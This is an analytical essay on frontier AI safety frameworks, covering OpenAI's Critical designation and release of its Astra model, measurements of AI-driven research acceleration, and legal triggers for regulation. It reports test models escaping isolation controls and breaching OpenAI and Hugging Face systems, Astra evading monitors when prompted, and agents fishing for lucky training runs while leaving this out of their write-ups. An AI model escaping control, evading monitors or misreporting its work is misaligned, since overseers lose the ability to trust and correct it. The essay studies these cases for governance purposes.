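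Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its central safety promise. A promise to pause is valuable because it binds the company when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic had used this one for more than two years as evidence that it was more careful than its rivals. Anthropic had also loosened its rules earlier. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the third level of safeguards, it issued version 2.2 of the rules, which narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against some insiders.

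Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone.

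The last of these is a strong reason to change a rule, since a company gains nothing by promising what it can't do. The argument about competitors is weaker, because Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. Whether it broke the promise depends on the terms. The policy always allowed amendments, and Anthropic withdrew the commitment before it had to act on it. That is different from ignoring the commitment, but people who had joined or trusted the company because of it are no better off than if Anthropic had ignored it.

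The difference between the two companies' promises soon had practical consequences. In August 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a pause in training, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevent the sort of behaviour that might require a pause. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Anthropic had said shortly before that it had found evidence of its models breaching real systems during tests, so guardrails that work well on products may still leave a gap in testing.

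### Astra from warning to release

Two events slowed OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026, and only the second involved a threshold. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that in July, models the company was testing with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not one of these models. OpenAI was still tightening its controls when Astra's test results came in.

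| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| From July 20 | Restricted training after the July incident, including a two-week pause for its latest models intended for release |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold |
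| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities |

#### The August restrictions

OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" conclusion on the night of August 6, after a few days of tests, and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting before it had proof was sensible, because waiting would have meant testing a possibly Critical model under the old controls. OpenAI limited Astra's access to networks and tools, added protection for the model's weights, and began monitoring all its work as an agent. It also voluntarily told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this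 could be the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

OpenAI slowed work on Astra, but the framework's words "halt further development" seem to require all work to stop until OpenAI has specified a standard for Critical models. The 2025 framework contains no such standard, since its detailed examples cover only the High level. OpenAI instead let work continue wherever it met new security rules, which it described in blog posts over the following weeks. This may be a fair reading of the framework, because the rules were a kind of specification. But it meant that OpenAI was working out what a Critical model needed while it had one waiting for release.

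The controls used substantial computing power and delayed work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the work being monitored. A significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold eleven days after the warning.

They did not slow OpenAI's research as a whole by much, because most of the computing power that Astra-class work lost went to other models. OpenAI's percentages for the first week allow an estimate of the total. Suppose Astra-class work had been using 100 units:

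- It lost 59.2 units, and other models gained 85 per cent of that, or about 50.
- Those 50 units were a 17.2 per cent increase for the other models, so they had been using about 293 units before.
- The total therefore fell from about 393 units to 384, or by roughly 2 per cent.

The figures cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. Moving the work broke no rule, because the threshold applied to Astra. The shift is harmless if a threshold is meant to contain one dangerous model, but a 2 per cent reduction achieves almost nothing if the aim is to give safety research time to catch up. OpenAI accepts that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover where the restricted computing power goes.

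#### The evidence for the designation

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits.

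OpenAI considered the evidence as a whole, as its framework allows, and chose the more cautious classification. Two systems are not obviously "many", so a company that wanted to avoid that classification could have used the word to keep Astra at High.

#### The safeguards for release

OpenAI then had to judge whether it had done enough to prevent people from misusing Astra and to prevent Astra from taking harmful actions nobody had authorised.

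OpenAI trained Astra to refuse misuse more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to stop the rest, including separate programs that screen for abuse, stricter refusals for accounts that look risky, and investigations afterwards. The announcement gives no figure for how many requests would get past Astra and these safeguards combined.

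OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. It built a test, based on the July incident, in which a model could attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI warned in a September 9 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

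The system card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI saw this mainly in tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, and found Astra better behaved overall. Still, monitoring is the backup when training fails, so one of OpenAI's two protections against unauthorised actions had become weaker in the model where it was most needed.

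OpenAI released Astra to the general public on September 3, and the company's president accompanied the release with talk of AGI. The only limit was on Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions, which went first to a small group of testers that Fortune (2026) described as a handful of partners. OpenAI planned to extend these functions to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

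### The company as its own examiner

Two days before the release, OpenAI announced in a single document that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It had said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model's abilities. But an outside expert who accepted the designation and doubted the safeguards had two days to object, and OpenAI did not have to respond.

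Astra is nonetheless some evidence that self-designation can work. OpenAI gave its own model its most serious label while preparing to sell shares, and accepted delays and extra costs as a result. That can be true even if, as a cynic might reply, "too dangerous to release in full" is also good advertising and the label delayed the launch by only a few weeks.

A less careful decision would be much harder to see. Outsiders can examine a company's announcement that a model has reached a danger threshold, but they may have nothing to examine if the company decides that the model falls just short, especially if the model stays inside the company. OpenAI promises to publish test results for major releases, but it may summarise or redact them.

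The quality of the decision also depends on who prepares it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework would not settle the dispute, since it leaves staff and resources to the company's leadership.

Developers enforce their operating rules on themselves too. In August OpenAI set a rule that staff were expected to pause work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert in the most urgent category was false. On September 20 a model in training reached the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two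 and a half hours. If the alert was in the most urgent category, OpenAI far exceeded its own limit. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, a stronger response than its August rule required. The public knows all this because OpenAI reported it, and another company could have kept the delay secret.

### Rewriting the rules as models approach them

A threshold is most useful when a company sets it before knowing which product it will delay. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their frameworks as their models have come closer to the thresholds.

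In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that it would deal with the problem through rules for its products. This is defensible, since propaganda does its damage gradually and in ways that are hard to measure. It also means that no result on a persuasion test, however alarming, can now stop a release under the framework.

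In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but Astra arrived before the update. On August 18, when Astra was already restricted, the company was still promising a revision, and in September it judged the model by the conditions it had written in 2025. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A framework for doing this was still being prepared.

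Developers reply that they must be able to change their rules because they are still learning what the dangers are. The July incident supports this argument. The 2025 framework concentrates on releases, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible for the incident was a research model OpenAI never planned to release. A company that had promised not to change its framework would have kept a gap it knew about. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety falls short. These rules are stricter, and few critics would want OpenAI to wait for permission to adopt them.

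The argument for flexibility therefore supports tightening a rule much better than loosening one. A revision can do both at once, as Anthropic's did when it added risk reports and dropped the general promise to pause. Readers then have to compare versions clause by clause to see what was removed. At OpenAI, the leadership that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold also approves changes to the threshold. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union. The *Framework* says that the two documents overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers have to follow changes in both.

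A developer could keep the flexibility it needs and invite less suspicion if it applied stricter rules at once but looser ones only to models whose training began after it published the change. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have imposed its new security controls on Astra overnight, as it did, but could not have raised the Critical threshold so that Astra fell below it. A developer that found an old requirement impossible to meet could ask an outside body to approve an exception and publish the reasons. The rule would be a small burden for a careful company, and would matter most when a finished model failed a test and someone senior proposed changing the test.

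## Measuring the automation of AI research

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its Preparedness Framework also lists AI's ability to improve itself as one of the three dangers the company tracks most closely, and the only one of the three with a target date. If a test found that a new model could run experiments as well as OpenAI's own staff, the result would be both a success for the company's research program and a warning of a dangerous capability.

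On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built the "automated AI research intern" it had promised for that month. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an essay that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the same day. Pachocki warned that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The strongest argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences against AI. Kahn finds this argument circular. It works only if automated research helps the defence more than it adds to the danger, and measuring the speed of research can't show whether it does.

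The double role also affects how a developer might skew its figures. A company wants the measured speed-up to be large when it explains to investors how it will beat its rivals, but small when it decides whether it needs new safeguards.

### Where each company draws the line

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025. Anthropic revised its wording in July 2026, and Cotra (2026) summarises the new version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

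| Threshold | What crosses it | Speed-up named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The equivalent of giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Five times |
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, plausibly because of AI | Twice |
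| Google DeepMind, lower level | AI has sped up AI development substantially compared with historical rates | None |
| Google DeepMind, upper level | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" improving AI at Google, at a similar cost | None |

A company whose progress had exactly doubled would have crossed Anthropic's threshold if AI was a plausible cause. It could argue either that it had reached Google DeepMind's lower level or that it had not. It would be far short of OpenAI's speed test for the Critical level, which OpenAI illustrates with an improvement as large as that from its o1 model to o3, made in about four weeks.

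OpenAI's target of an "intern" sounds very similar to its High threshold, which refers to a mid-career engineer. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, so OpenAI can announce that it has built one without conceding that it has crossed the threshold. But an "intern" that completes tasks that take a skilled researcher several days may be as useful as the engineer. OpenAI's September report does not relate the target to the threshold.

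### OpenAI's research intern

By "research intern", OpenAI means AI that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. The definition is modest because it does not specify a success rate or limit how much direction the system may need.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. In January 2026, the median researcher by usage relied on them only a little. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours.

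Kahn's article presents the last figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but OpenAI counted the time agents spent running. One agent per researcher, running around the clock, would account for nearly all of that figure, since three eight-hour days make twenty-four hours. An agent that reruns a broken script until morning adds far more to the total than one that finds the fault in ten minutes. Measuring spending has the same defect, because a wasteful agent costs more than an efficient one. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these numbers. Its "researchers" also include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

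Success rates would be better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge sessions in which researchers gave agents a task, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, which may have been the ones with the vaguest and most research-like goals. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, which is compatible with an intern who works under direction. But the figure doesn't distinguish between a one-word approval and an idea that saved the experiment, since either might count as an intervention. It also covers tasks of at most one working day, while the definition includes tasks that take several days.

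Some of the most convincing evidence is mundane. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal help channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Nobody had a target for these numbers or a reason to inflate them. They are good evidence that researchers now ask agents instead of colleagues about crashed training runs.

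They are much weaker evidence about the rest of research. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification, which divides the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025. The intern claim is believable as OpenAI defines it, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result.

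### When part of the work becomes ten times faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Writing code and running experiments take up 60 of them, and people spend the other 40 choosing the question, checking results and deciding what to do next. Agents then make the first part ten times faster, so it takes 6 days. The project now takes 46 days:

100 / (40 + 60/10) = 100/46 ≈ 2.2

The whole becomes about 2.2 times faster. Further improvements to the same part have limited benefit, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

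| Change | Days left | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Code and experiments 10 times faster | 46 | 2.2 times faster |
| Code and experiments 100 times faster | 40.6 | 2.5 times faster |
| Code and experiments 10 times faster, human work twice as fast | 26 | 3.8 times faster |

After the first change, people's work takes 40 of the 46 days, or 87 per cent, so any manager who wants to go faster will look for ways to shorten it. Those 40 days include the time people spend checking what the agents did and deciding whether to stop. The company's own oversight therefore partly limits the speed-up, and a developer under pressure could remove that limit by checking less. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how much confidence developers have in their monitoring.

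The calculation assumes that the project stays the same, but researchers tend to use more code when it takes less effort to produce. Thomas Kwa of METR applied the idea to code output. If the other work is a strict bottleneck and took half of everybody's time, for example, faster coding can at most double total code. A company that reports a much larger rise is probably writing a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

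Researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they estimated that it raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered its 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent.

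A controlled trial should be more accurate than surveys, but newer AI tools have made trials hard to run. When METR (2026) repeated its experiment, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helps most, and METR considers its estimate of AI's effect a likely lower bound. Surveys, by contrast, probably exaggerate the effect.

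### A correct conclusion with poor support

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May 2026, METR reviewed the argument with the help of some non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic problem was that Anthropic had argued against full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before then.

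METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but by May it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field.

METR published two versions of the review. It recommends the first, which covers Anthropic's report as originally written, over the second, which it wrote in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, so readers in May had a careful assessment of a model that was no longer Anthropic's strongest.

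### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR next examined the possibility overlooked in the February report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI.

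Their main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR settled on "around twice" but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

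All of this concerns well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding without that qualification, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A model can improve twice as fast at problems with clear answers while improving more slowly at work that needs judgement. Benchmark scores are also nearing their maximum, which makes any estimate based on them less certain.

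#### What caused the acceleration

A doubling alone does not show that AI did the work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that technique, and such inventions can speed up progress without any automation of research.

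METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life".

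The 80 per cent figure matters most for Anthropic's threshold and is the hardest for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible concern, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

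There are reasons to trust that judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its finding is unlikely to simply reflect its expectations. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

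#### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

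The public wording was accurate, but it made an uncertain result look like a clear pass. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it. That goes slightly beyond the public evidence. METR's estimate of 1.9 compares recent progress with the average over nineteen months, whereas Anthropic's rule uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's earlier progress came in spurts, comparing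 recent progress with the fastest spurt would give a lower figure. It is fair to say that Anthropic has "plausibly crossed" the threshold, which should be enough for a company that treats its threshold as a warning.

#### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra also works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher.

1. A model improves because its developer uses more training computation or better methods. The growth of computation has not sped up, so better methods have to supply the whole acceleration. If they supplied half of earlier progress, they must now improve three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If they supplied two thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
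2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that progress rises with the square root of each. Labour must then increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easy ideas first. After several months at the faster pace, each new idea takes more work, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

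A tenfold increase here means that every researcher does ten days' work in one day, which is far more than each would gain by hiring nine assistants. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The agreement is striking, but METR's experience with surveys is a reason not to rely on it.

The result depends heavily on the second step, which lets extra labour make up for scarce computation. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, as in Kwa's argument about code, even unlimited labour could not have doubled the pace. The doubling would then have to come from something else, such as better use of the same chips.

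### Epoch's test of invention

Epoch AI took the opposite approach and left people out of the work. Its InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tests whether a model can make a discovery that human researchers made recently but that the model has not read about.

The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Neither model had seen the paper. Each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, which meant coming up with ideas, writing the code, running experiments and deciding what to try next.

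On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for the extra time. Even this seems to have come from techniques the model had learned in training. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, even though their working notes indicated that this would inflate the figures. Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Anyone who used these agents for research would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time the agents save.

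GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, released while Epoch was finishing the study, had apparently learned about SDPO in training, but neither matched the original paper. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the method, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Models therefore still have difficulty implementing a good idea, even when they don't have to come up with it themselves.

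Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it had agents do research without internet access. No agent produced a fundamentally new method, and the best results came from combining techniques like those already in the literature. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

Epoch's test has two weaknesses. First, it compares the models with a single published success, which most human researchers would probably also fail to match on a fixed budget. A score of 15 per cent therefore shows how far the models fall short of good published research, which is a higher standard than an ordinary week's work. Second, the test goes out of date quickly because newer models have been trained on the paper, so Epoch will need a new discovery for each generation of models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues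 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities of public models in this area are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### How all of these findings can be true

In the hypothetical 100-day project, a human team works more than twice as fast when an agent does the coding and experiments ten times faster and people do the rest. If the same agent runs the entire project, with nobody to choose the question or discard a bad result, it may produce nothing of value. METR studied something like the first arrangement, and Epoch studied something like the second. OpenAI's intern fits the first arrangement because its definition requires human direction.

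The inflated write-ups that Epoch found are also consistent with METR's estimate. METR measured the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, and any time the company's researchers lose checking their agents' work has already slowed that pace.

Epoch used publicly available models, while METR's figures included internal ones. Mowshowitz notes that an analyst looking only at public models could have seen one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

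Each kind of study is relevant to a different kind of threshold. Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's lower one depend on how fast research is progressing. METR's work is the relevant evidence for these, and it suggests that Anthropic is at or near its threshold. Google DeepMind's upper level and OpenAI's "research-scientist agent" require AI to do the research itself, and Epoch's results indicate that the models it tested were well short of that. A developer that cited only Epoch's results could sound reassuring even if its research was moving twice as fast as before.

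| Study | What the evaluator could use | What it could not do or show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's intern claim, September 2026 | Its own internal data | OpenAI judged its own target |
| METR's review, May 2026 | Anthropic's report and some unpublished material | It did not cover Mythos Preview |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and forecasts, and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence from readers |
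| Epoch's InnovationEval, October 2026 | Public models, with a task and chips of Epoch's choosing | It could not test a company's unreleased models |

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's access did not include unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR needs Anthropic's permission to return, whereas Epoch can repeat its experiment whenever it can pay for the chips. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect the access that companies give it in future.

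## Choosing what should trigger a legal duty

METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic let it in. A law can compel that kind of access, but it first has to identify the companies or models it applies to, usually before any outsider has examined them. Legislators can choose from five basic triggers or mix them:

- the computing power that goes into training a model
- the abilities a model shows in tests
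- the size or spending of its developer
- what people use the model for, or how many people use it
- what the developer says about itself, whether an aim it has announced or a danger label it has given its own model

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, starts with the law's purpose. For example, a law that aims to spare start-ups can use head count or revenue, while one that aims to prevent a particular misuse can use tests of the relevant ability. Legislators then have to consider when the triggering fact becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on an earlier version in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggested also considering how easily a developer can avoid the rule, how clearly it can tell whether the rule applies, and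 how well the rule will work over time.

| Trigger | Known before training ends? | Can an outsider measure it? | Easy to avoid? | How soon out of date? | Clear enough to punish someone under? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Mostly, through chip suppliers | Hard with the same methods, easier with new ones | Within a few years | Yes, with fixed counting rules |
| Tested capability | Rarely | Only with access to the model | Fairly easy | Slowly for the ability, quickly for the test | Only with a named test and pass mark |
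| Developer's spending | Yes | Yes, by audit | Hard for a large company | Slowly | Yes |
| Use or number of users | Rarely | Partly | Varies | Slowly for a use, quickly for a number | Yes, if the law names the use |
| Developer's own words | Yes | Yes, if published | Very easy | Whenever the company rewrites them | Rarely |

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) ranked eleven possible measures on similar questions and concluded that training compute was the most suitable for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

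### Counting computing power

A developer has to budget for chips, so it can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. The cloud company that supplies the chips can confirm the total without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler also considered a rule based on compute hard to evade, because a developer that uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model. If the rule relied on test scores instead, a developer could deliberately lower its model's score without removing the ability being tested.

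A developer can more easily stay below a compute threshold if it changes its methods. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier abilities while doing so: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and giving a model far more computing power when it answers questions. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by SB 1047, a California bill from the same year.

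Someone also has to decide which computation counts towards the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include computation used to produce artificial training data, computation from a failed run that engineers restarted from a saved copy, or computation used for learning after release. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In 2024 this would have left out little, since fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent, but a year later industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent of the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches of a project would let developers hide substantial parts of their work.

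These disputes matter mainly to developers near the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo expect most developers to know whether they are above or below it, because models differ so much in the compute they use. The more basic weakness is that compute is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions with several layers of proxies are especially likely to diverge from their purpose.

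### Regulating the use

A law can instead regulate how people use a model rather than the model itself. This works well for harms that depend on the setting, such as biased hiring. It works poorly for the particular dangers of frontier models, because someone can steal a model, or the model can deceive its developer, before any customer has used it.

Rules about use can also cover more than expected. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required written assessments from companies using AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post.

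A law could base the duty on how many people use a model instead of what they use it for. The number of users would show how much depends on the model, but only after its release, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people use it.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers rather than particular models. Their sample trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The spending counts if its "express or foreseeable aim" is a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning or adaptability at least comparable to a typical person's.

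They mainly argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training secret, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing both. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

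They compare frontier AI with banking. Regulators approve each drug because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its failure can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. AI products change constantly, and their safety depends on what the developer keeps doing.

A company-based rule also avoids arguments about when an updated model counts as a new one. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on major new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its systems. These reports would include research models such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, which a law limited to released models would not have covered.

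A developer might try to escape the duty by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already disregard such divisions in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. An attempt would also be obvious, because so few companies spend this much on AI.

The objection that size is a poor guide to danger is harder to answer. The California experts point out that DeepSeek, a small company, built a very influential model, while a rule based on company size could cover a large company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on AI research would exempt the large company but still miss the small developer. If a start-up trained a model entirely on code and found that the model could break into hospital computers, the law would not cover it, because it had spent far less than $1 billion.

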